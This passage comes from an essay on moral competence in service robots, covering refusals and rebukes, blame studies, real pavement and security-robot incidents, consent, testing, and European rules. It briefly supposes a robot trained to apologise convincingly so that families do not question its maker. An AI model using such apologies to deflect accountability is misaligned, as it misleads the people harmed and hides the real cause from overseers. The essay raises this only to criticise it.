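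Participants then answered the same questions again. Compared with the group that saw the harmless request, those who saw the robot ask which computer to knock over moved towards thinking that knocking one over was permissible, and that the robot thought so too. The groups differed by about one standard deviation on both questions, which is a large difference.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the change. Someone who casually tells a robot to knock over a computer gives the impression that the computer isn't worth much. Their next experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), largely dealt with this problem because both groups heard the same request. A man alone in an office with two cash boxes told the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box". One group heard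 Pepper ask which one he meant, and the other heard it say that it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden.

The 80 participants thought the theft more permissible if they heard the robot's question than if they heard its refusal. The experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it, because no participant saw the request without a reply. Both experiments measured opinions just after a short video. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, or whether it would make anyone more likely to steal.

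The refusal came from a program that Jackson and Williams wrote to fix the problem. It simulates every likely meaning of an instruction before the robot says anything. If none is acceptable and feasible, the robot explains why. If several are, it asks only about those. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and starts on it.

The last step could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose a nurse says "Give him his tablets" when there are two bottles by the bed, one of which the robot is not allowed to handle. The robot would give him tablets from the permitted bottle, although the nurse may have meant the other one. Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot should wait for confirmation when a wrong assumption could have serious consequences, as it could in medicine.

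### Proportionate rebukes

A refusal can also be too harsh or too mild. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two people the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room to take a phone call. The other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replies with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

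Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for someone who only wanted a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like the robot less. They thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the attempted theft of a wallet, though the evidence was weaker. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot should choose the milder reply when uncertain. This is good advice for hints, but likeability is a poor guide to how a robot should respond to attempted theft, because a robot could stay popular by never objecting firmly to anything.

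Neither reply changed whether participants thought the robot would be allowed to comply. So a robot can ask a question without weakening a norm. "Are you sure you should be asking me?" challenges the request instead of taking it for granted, as "Which cash box?" does.

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, proposed a formula for choosing a proportionate reply. They call it naive and use it mainly to show what it leaves out. The value of a reply A to a person v who has violated a norm is

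U = Σ (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|) − Σ I(Oᵢ, v) × F(v, A)

Both sums cover everyone who hears the reply, including v. Sₐ is how serious the violation really is, Sᵢ is how serious listener i thinks it is, and S꜀ is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum rewards a reply for correcting listeners' beliefs. I is how much v cares about her image in front of each listener, and F is how much the reply damages that image, so the second sum penalizes a reply for embarrassing her.

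Suppose a carer tells a robot to read out a private letter from a resident's desk while a colleague listens. On a ten-point scale, the violation has a severity of 6, but the carer thinks it is a 2 and her colleague thinks it is a 5. A mild reply from the robot suggests a severity of 4 and damages the carer's image by 1 point. A firm reply suggests a 6 and damages her image by 4 points. For simplicity, suppose the carer cares only about her colleague's opinion, with a weight of 1.

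| Reply | Beliefs corrected | Embarrassment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, in front of the colleague | (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm, in front of the colleague | (4 − 0) + (1 − 0) = 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firm, in private | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot should refuse and speak to the carer privately, as a tactful person would. But the formula doesn't account for the resident who owns the letter. Wen and Williams point out that victims may need someone to speak up for them, or may prefer to speak for themselves. They add that embarrassment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of listeners, and that a little embarrassment may do the offender good.

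Some people worry about robots policing human behaviour. A robot that rebukes carers has to monitor them all day, and a manager could ask it for a list of everything they did wrong. A care home that wants its robot to refuse improper orders doesn't need it to comment on every other lapse it detects.

### Reasons, causes and prevention

Briggs and colleagues want robots to use Malle's account of blame to judge how severe a rebuke should be. By the same account, a robot should give its reasons for what it did on purpose. If it caused harm unintentionally, it should explain whether it could and should have prevented the harm.

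A single accident can require both kinds of explanation. Suppose a robot moves an old man's walking frame out of the way to mop up some water. He stands up, reaches for the frame and falls. The robot moved the frame on purpose and for a good reason, since someone might have slipped on the water. But it didn't mean him to fall, so his daughter will also want to know what it could have done to prevent this. Perhaps its camera showed him leaning forward, and it could have put the frame back or asked him to stay seated. If it tells her only that it moved the frame to mop the floor, its answer is true but sounds like an excuse.

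If the robot's camera was pointing at the floor, the robot could not have detected that he was about to stand. Whether what happened could have been prevented is then a question for the people who designed the robot to mop without keeping track of anyone nearby. A good explanation from the robot would include where the camera was pointing, so that the daughter knows whom to ask next.

The explanation also has to be true. When the NAO said there was no support ahead, it was reporting the sonar reading that had stopped it, although Briggs and Scheutz had hand-written the rules that turned such facts into sentences. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot needs an explicit record of its norms, because a system that has only learned from examples has no principle to cite. In 2021, they warned against using language models such as GPT-3 to write a robot's replies in morally sensitive settings,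 because such models produced fluent text whether or not it was accurate or moral.

Today's planners use much more capable models, which can cite many principles to explain a choice. Testers can check whether the cited principle affected the choice. If a robot says it won't take a resident outside because she has no coat, they can give her a coat and repeat the request. If it still refuses, its explanation was at best incomplete. It would also help if the robot recorded, as events happened, its instructions, its sensor readings and any rule that blocked a plan, because a model asked for an explanation a week later may invent a plausible one.

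The robot shouldn't give everyone the full explanation. It may tell the son who wants to take his mother to his car that she would rather stay, but it shouldn't tell him that she is frightened of his driving, though she may want the nurse to know.

### How people blame robots

People blame robots, at least to some extent. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which wrongly told them they had not done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than they would a vending machine. The wrong was small, but the students experienced it themselves, so this study is more relevant to service robots than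 most of the later ones, in which people read about imaginary deaths.

In the best-known of those later studies, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a runaway train in a mine and a choice to sacrifice one person to save four. More participants permitted a robot to make the sacrifice than permitted a human to. Participants also rated blame out of 100.

| | Sacrificed one to save four | Did nothing | Difference |
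|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 53.8 | 18.2 | 35.6 |
| Robot | 40.6 | 31.8 | 8.8 |

Participants blamed the human far more for acting than for doing nothing, but for the robot the difference was small. They apparently expected the robot to save the larger number of people, or at least excused it less for doing nothing. However, this is not a service scenario, and a care home can learn very little from it about how a family would react if a robot failed to bring a resident lunch.

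Later studies have only partly confirmed the result. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports three further studies that went beyond the original finding, with people blaming the robot more for doing nothing than for acting. Participants seemed to be picturing a mechanical-looking robot. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarises the research up to then: studies had consistently found, including in Japan, that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but had often found that people blame the two similarly for acting. When researchers showed pictures, people judged humanlike robots and AI systems without bodies much as they judged humans. People might therefore judge a care robot with a face differently from one that looks like a trolley.

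Starr and colleagues changed the story so that a repairman had to decide, and a human or robot assistant advised him. On a ten-point scale of blame, robots that advised doing nothing averaged 5.3, against 3.4 for humans who gave the same advice. For advising the sacrifice, the averages were 4.2 and 3.3, a difference too small to be conclusive. But the robots' averages exclude 38.9% of the 370 people who read about a robot adviser, because those people said that a robot was not a proper target of blame.

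Other experiments have had different results. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants in one experiment blamed an AI more than a human for acting in a similar runaway-trolley dilemma. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether the agent was human or machine.

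*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a rescuer had to act. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim of an accident than of one that saved the two people who had caused it. So people don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible.

The dilemmas closest to service work are in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018). In one, an assistant robot cooks healthy food for an elderly man with health problems and does exercises with him. Wächter and Lindner concluded that companion robots may do better to follow rules or values than to calculate which action produces the most good overall. The mining story seemed to suggest nearly the opposite, and this difference is a good reason not to base a care robot's design on people's reactions to runaway-train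 dilemmas.

### Who answers for the wrong tablets?

None of these experiments can show that a robot deserves blame, but Malle offers a practical reason for blaming robots. People blame each other partly to change each other's behaviour, and a robot that learns could use blame to identify which norm it broke and do better next time. This could work even if the robot has no free will and feels no guilt.

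Other writers want to keep responsibility with people. Johnson and Miller think calling a machine a moral agent draws attention away from the people who designed and deployed it. Bryson regards robots as tools and warns that treating them like people leads to bad decisions about who is responsible. Sharkey also thinks people must remain responsible for what robots do.

Suppose a man buys a robot to bring his wife her tablets. The robot reads the label on each box and compares it with her prescription, which takes half a minute. He finds this tedious, so whenever it stops to read, he tells it not to bother because hers is the box on the left. The robot learns from its owner's corrections, and after two weeks it takes the box on the left without reading the label. Then a neighbour tidies the shelf and swaps the boxes. The robot gives the woman her husband's blood-pressure tablets, and she faints.

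On Malle's account, the robot caused the harm unintentionally but was able to prevent it, because its camera was working and it could read labels. Preventing such mistakes was also its job. Blaming the robot might do some good too, because it may go back to reading labels if the husband shouts at it.

But the robot may also learn to take the box on the right, or to bring tablets only when he is out of the room. It can learn from blame that something went wrong without necessarily learning what. A human carer could work out the rest because she knows what tablets are for, and a robot with a good model of the situation might too. The husband would help by explaining the mistake instead of just shouting.

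A deeper problem is that the robot learns from his anger the same way it learned from his impatience. If it gives his corrections as much weight as a pharmacist's, another fortnight of his impatience could undo the lesson. His blame also corrects only his own robot. If other owners have trained theirs to skip the labels, only the maker can correct them all.

Johnson and Miller's approach works better here, because it directs attention to the people who could have prevented the accident. The husband knew that boxes can move. The maker sold a medicine-handling robot whose owner could remove its most important safety check by complaining to it. The maker could easily have prevented this. Both can apologise, and the maker can pay compensation and change the product. Liability law determines how much each owes.

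The company can be held to its decision to sell a robot that anyone in the house could retrain, even if it didn't foresee this particular result. People can't always foresee what a robot will learn, and perhaps nobody at the company imagined that an owner would object to reading labels. A dog's owner is in a similar position when the dog bites someone for the first time.

These writers can accept Malle's practical point, and Bryson could welcome a robot that improves when people criticise it, because that makes it a better tool. The two views conflict only if blaming the robot leads people to blame its maker less. Meier and colleagues' third study offers some evidence that this could happen. The more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. A company could exploit this by training its robot to apologise convincingly. If the robot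 accepts the blame, the family may never ask why it had stopped reading labels.

It would be better for the robot to say that it gave her the wrong tablets because it no longer reads the labels, and that it stopped reading them after her husband told it eleven times to stop. This would honestly explain its conduct without claiming a responsibility it can't fulfil. The explanation might embarrass him, but his wife and her doctor need it to prevent another accident.

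The robot could also have prevented the accident by refusing to learn from the instruction "Don't bother with the label", which should have failed the test of permissibility because it put somebody else at risk. Briggs and Scheutz's system already reserves some tasks for an administrator. A maker could protect the label check in the same way, so that only a pharmacist could switch it off. This would override a legitimate user in his own home, but the tablets were his wife's, and she had never agreed to let the robot skip the check.

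## What homes, hospitals and public places would require

What a service robot needs depends on where it works, who is around it and how quickly a person can step in. A locked label check would have kept a woman from taking her husband's tablets, for example, but a pizza delivery robot doesn't need one. In each of four settings, ordinary measures would prevent many foreseeable failures, but only the robot could prevent a few others.

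| Setting | People affected | Foreseeable failures | Ordinary measures | What the robot would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private home | Owner, partner, children, guests | Spies on one adult for another; obeys a sick owner who wants no help | No reports on other adults; a nurse on call | To notice signs of illness and call the nurse |
| Hospital or care home | Patients, room-mates, relatives, staff | Delivers the wrong drug; keeps lifting someone who wants to stop; frightens a confused patient | Barcodes; a carer beside every lift; no robots on some wards | To recognise refusal and distress, including without words |
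| Shop or airport | Customers, travellers, children, staff | Ignores a call for help; runs into a toddler | A button that reaches a person; low speed; honest signs | To tell a plea for help from an obstruction |
| Pavement | Walkers, wheelchair users, people with guide dogs | Blocks a kerb ramp; cuts across a wheelchair; drives into an emergency | Better waiting places; restricted routes | To predict where people are going and clear the way within seconds |

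### Private homes

Some people who live with a household robot may not have chosen it. Suppose a man tells the robot to message him whenever his wife goes out. The order comes from the registered owner and puts nobody in immediate physical danger. A morally competent robot might infer that he is trying to control her, but it would have very little evidence. The maker can protect her more reliably by building a robot that never reports one adult's movements to another without the first adult's agreement. That rule could leave families unaware that a relative with dementia has wandered off, so the maker could let a doctor or social worker switch the reports on in those cases.

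The robot can pass other decisions to a person if it can recognise when to call one. Suppose a woman of 80 wakes with slurred speech and tells her robot not to bother anyone. She may only be tired, or she may be having a stroke that has affected her judgement. The robot can call a nurse, who can ask her to smile and lift both arms, then decide whether to overrule her. But the robot has to detect the slurring and treat a possible stroke as something that can't wait until morning. It also needs a default in case the connection fails, such as ringing for an ambulance, and she should be able to choose that default while she is well.

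### Hospitals and care homes

Carers already have views on which jobs suit a robot. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched short videos of four robots: a cart that delivers supplies, a machine that lifts patients into bed, a robot that measures vital signs such as blood pressure, and a powered frame (an exoskeleton) that helps the wearer walk. They rated each robot on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about ethics.

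Participants liked all four robots, with average overall ratings ranging from 5.46 for the lifting robot in the United States to 6.59 for the exoskeleton in Mexico and Chile. They were much less sure that they would use one in the next two years, with averages between 3.55 and 4.85. They thought the lifting robot less useful than the cart or the vital-signs robot, and they judged the cart and the exoskeleton more ethical than the other two, though these differences were small.

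The written answers are more helpful for setting requirements. One participant asked who would be blamed if a robot took the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Scanning barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband would prevent most such mistakes without any moral reasoning. Another participant pointed out that somebody would have to watch the lifting robot throughout, so it might take up staff time on a busy ward. Many others wanted a person to be able to intervene. If a hospital meets this demand, a lifting robot can reduce the strain on nurses' backs but can't make up for a shortage of nurses.

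If a patient changes her mind while a robot is lifting her, the robot needs to recognise the refusal, which may be only a stiffened arm, and lower her gently or hold her until the carer beside the bed takes over.

Some participants thought patients would feel less exposed with a machine than with a human helper, while others feared that being moved by a machine would be undignified. Both can be true of different patients, so the hospital should ask each one which they prefer. Participants in all three countries doubted that robots belonged on psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was and could be frightened or hurt. Keeping robots off those wards is sensible until someone has tested them there.

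This survey is better evidence of what carers worry about than of how robots behave. Londoño and colleagues recruited participants through an online panel, and the participants gave their ratings in response to videos.

### Shops, airports and parks

In 2019, a fight broke out in the car park of a public park in Huntington Park, California. Cogo Guebara ran to the park's security robot, an egg-shaped machine about five feet tall with "POLICE" on its body, and pushed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way. She kept pushing the button, then crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face. A man with her finally dialled 911. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes the robot continuing along its usual route, humming and asking visitors to keep the park clean, while an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head.

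The robot's button called Knightscope instead of the police. Knightscope had made the robot and leased it to the city. The police chief said that was why his department had not advertised the feature, but it had not put up a sign either.

A robot with moral competence might have recognised that Guebara was frightened, but a working connection to the police would have helped her more. Even a cover over the button would have been an improvement, because she would have known to dial 911 at once. The button and the word "POLICE" led her to expect help, and she lost time relying on them. Accurate signs would have made the robot a weaker deterrent, though. A Knightscope executive confirmed that it deters crime partly because people don't know what it can do. A worker at the park's snack bar said that visitors felt secure enough to leave their children there.

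The same model of security robot also patrols airports and petrol stations. Even with the button connected, the robot would need to recognise that something was wrong if someone shouted for help from across a departure hall, or if a lost child started following it because it looked friendly. It would then need to alert a guard, who could decide what to do.

Telepolis' *Service Robots in Public Spaces* raises the question of what happens if people misuse an emergency button, or if an unqualified person switches the robot off. The emergency phone in a lift is a good model for the button, because it connects the caller to someone who can tell a prank from a real problem. Anyone should be able to stop a security robot that weighs almost 400 pounds. A needless stop interrupts the patrol for only a few minutes, but in 2016 one of these machines ran into a small boy in a Californian shopping centre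 and bruised him.

### Pavements

Delivery robots have to deal with people who are not connected to the sender, the customer or the company. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane road when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp. It didn't move as the walk signal ended. As the traffic light turned green, she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck. In CityLab (2019), she called the robot "incapable of understanding the consequences of its actions".

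She was right about the robot, but it would have needed little understanding to avoid trapping her. Its maker, Starship, blamed a mapping error and said that its robots should wait behind the ramp, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The university suspended the tests within two hours of her complaint. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that the tests resumed after Starship changed the software.

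A better map would remove the usual cause of the problem if the robot had somewhere else to wait, which Ackerman doubted. A crowd or a fault might still stop a robot on a ramp. The robot would then need to detect that someone in the road is heading for the ramp and move off it, which engineers could write as a fixed rule. A remote operator would probably have been too slow, because Ackerman had only seconds.

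Predicting what pedestrians will do can also cause a robot to get in their way. In September 2025, a robot from another company, Serve Robotics, repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood. Serve said the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in his path, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The robot then detected someone close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state, and the scooter hit it. KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reports Chaney's statement that the robot then backed into him.

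Chaney could probably have got past a robot that kept to one side in a straight line. A robot that predicts badly may therefore do more harm than one that behaves simply, because pedestrians can predict the simple one. Stopping isn't always safe either. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. It hit nobody, but she and the dog had to find a way round it.

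Other incidents need different remedies. The AI Incident Database lists a Serve robot that rolled through a taped-off crime scene in 2022 and another that smashed a glass bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026. The first robot needed a rule that police tape means keep out. Knowledge of such norms would not have helped the second, which had failed to detect the glass.

Cities can also restrict the robots. According to a June 2026 BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Toronto has kept them off its pavements since 2021 and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. In Glendale, California, councillors at first didn't know which company had sent the robots. One councillor wants insurance requirements, accessibility standards and limits in crowded places. Living Streets complains in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026) that the robots operate in Britain without any explicit law on their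 use.

After a delivery robot bumped into her from behind in Philadelphia, Li Gordon-Washington could not find out which government agency, if any, recorded complaints (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A city could fix this by requiring a phone number on every robot and keeping its own record of the calls.

### Who has agreed to this?

Informed consent, which a hospital might use to settle many of these problems, requires that patients receive the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues, mainly from Canadian law, that social robots make both understanding and free agreement difficult.

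A robot's appearance can mislead people about what it does. A robot might close its eyes while a patient undresses but keep recording through a camera in its chest. Telling her about the camera on a form days earlier may not be enough, because the closed eyes still make her feel unobserved.

People find it hard to refuse a robot, so their agreement may not be free. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues discuss, participants knew they could stop a series of dull tasks at any time. Whenever they tried, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. Some explained that they did so because they didn't think it could respond to anything unexpected. People also give in to pushy doctors, but a hospital can make sure that its robot asks once and accepts the answer.

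Berzuk and colleagues admit that some mismatch between a social robot's appearance and its abilities is unavoidable. They suggest making the mismatch as obvious as possible and limiting it to things that matter little to a person's decision. For example, a painted smile probably has little effect on whether someone accepts lunch from a robot, but closed eyes greatly affect whether they undress in front of it.

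Staff could show a patient the robot, tell her who can see through its cameras, and ask her to explain this back. The robot should then ask for her consent again before each lift. If she has dementia, a relative may be able to agree on her behalf, as one of the surveyed carers proposed. But even if a relative has agreed, the robot shouldn't lift her while she is pushing it away.

Consent cannot protect people who are never asked for it. A hospital patient's room-mate signs no consent form, and a pedestrian who objects to delivery robots can only walk somewhere else. Berzuk and colleagues point out that the law of negligence exists partly to protect people who have not agreed to a risk. A robot that works near such people has to be acceptable without their consent, so its makers need to set stricter limits on what it may do to bystanders than to a willing owner.

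### Testing before deployment

The oldest proposal for testing a machine's morals is the Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In Allen and colleagues' version, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with no clues to which is which. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance would allow. With 100 pairs, the machine would fail by the usual statistical standard if the judge got at least 59 right, because a judge who guessed would do that well less than 5% of the time.

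Allen and his co-authors doubted their own test, partly because being indistinguishable from people might be too low a standard. A robot that walked into bedrooms without knocking would pass if the home's carers did the same. A good robot could also fail, because a judge might identify it by its constant patience. Asking the judge which of the two acted worse would solve that problem.

Service robots pose a further difficulty because somebody has to select the morally significant actions before the judge can read about them. If a linen cart drives round a man on the floor, it records a delivery made on time, so nobody looking through its records would select that delivery.

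Testing a robot in stages makes more sense, starting with the cheapest. Scenario benchmarks come first because they can rule out a bad planner early. If a model's plan in a written scenario is to keep feeding a patient who turns her head away, it shouldn't control a robot that feeds real patients.

Testers can next simulate a resident collapsing in front of the cart thousands of times, varying the light, her clothes and the clutter in the corridor. But they can only simulate situations they have thought of. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the engineer Vijay Kumar compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that meet situations nobody has yet modelled. For instance, clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than dirty glass, and a simulated street may not include that difference.

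The third stage is a field trial, first with actors and then with the people the robot will serve. The Pittsburgh case shows how a trial can miss a fault. Starship's robots had spent the summer on campus, usually with a human handler a few feet behind, and the company said it had completed thorough tests with disability organisations. Ackerman got stuck days after the robots began going out alone. A handler would probably have moved the robot off the ramp before anyone noticed a problem. Testers should therefore count every intervention by a handler as a robot failure, even if nothing bad happened.

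Field trials are also poor at detecting rare failures. If a robot makes *n* similar, independent visits to residents' rooms without a serious failure, its testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 good visits, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 visits without a serious failure, or more than two years at 40 visits a day. Testers therefore have to stage the rare cases.

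Some failures will appear only after the robot is in use, so someone other than the maker should be able to read its logs. The logs should show when a person took over. They also create a privacy problem, especially if they include video. In 2023 Serve gave footage from one of its delivery robots to Los Angeles police, according to 404 Media. A care home should decide before the trial who may see the recordings and when it will delete them.

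### What the rules ask for

Three voluntary standards and three EU laws matter most for service robots in Europe. The standards are ISO 13482 on safety, BS 8611 on ethical design and IEEE 7001 on transparency. The laws are the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. All six place duties on the people who make, sell and use a robot, and none requires the robot itself to reason morally.

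| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | The 2014 edition is due for replacement | Makers identify hazards and reduce the risk |
| BS 8611 | A British guide from 2016, revised in 2023 | Designers assess ethical hazards, such as deception |
| IEEE 7001 | Standard of 2021 | Designers make behaviour explainable to several groups |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Makers meet health and safety requirements |
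| AI Act | In force in stages; most high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk AI control its risks |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers compensate people whom defective products harm |

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, requires makers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. A maker can often do this with a slower motor. The second edition, which was in its final approval stage in mid-2026, extends to service robots in personal and professional use. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, it will not cover medical applications. The public draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also set no requirements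 for robots that take part in road traffic, so it gave companies no guidance on where a robot should wait to cross the road.

BS 8611 comes closest to machine ethics, because it covers harms beyond injury, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. A designer who followed it would have had to consider what people in Huntington Park would expect of a machine marked "POLICE". But the responsible agents in the guide are people, not robots, and compliance is voluntary.

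IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At one of the higher levels for users, a robot can explain, when asked, why it just did something. At the next, it can say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A care-home resident could ask, "What would you do if I fell?" The robot could be transparent by truthfully answering that it would do nothing, so transparency alone doesn't ensure that it would help her.

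Of the binding laws, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a moral capacity. Certain machines whose behaviour develops after sale must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and tell operators what they are going to do and why. This is a modest version of what Malle calls moral communication. However, the requirement belongs to a passage on ergonomics, and a lifting robot could probably meet it without giving a moral reason, for example by announcing that it was about to lift a patient because it was nine o'clock. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine.

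The AI Act already bans some uses of AI that exploit a person's age or disability and cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Its stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI that recognises emotions or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and enable a person to oversee and stop the system. In a delegated moral role such as triage, the Act therefore relies on human oversight and does not require the machine to make moral judgements.

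The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The maker of the robot that learned to skip medicine labels would therefore struggle to blame the husband alone. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a breach of privacy by itself. If a robot announced a woman's HIV diagnosis to a waiting room, she would usually have to rely on data protection law instead.

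Liability also works slowly. In July 2026, a parking attendant in Arizona sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots had knocked her down in autumn 2023 (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). A court may eventually compensate her, but nearly three years passed before she filed the case.

These laws let makers choose how to prevent harm, whether through moral competence, a better sensor or a smaller motor. That freedom is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but a care home that wants its feeding robot to stop when a resident turns her head away should write this into the purchase contract and test it before the robot feeds any residents.
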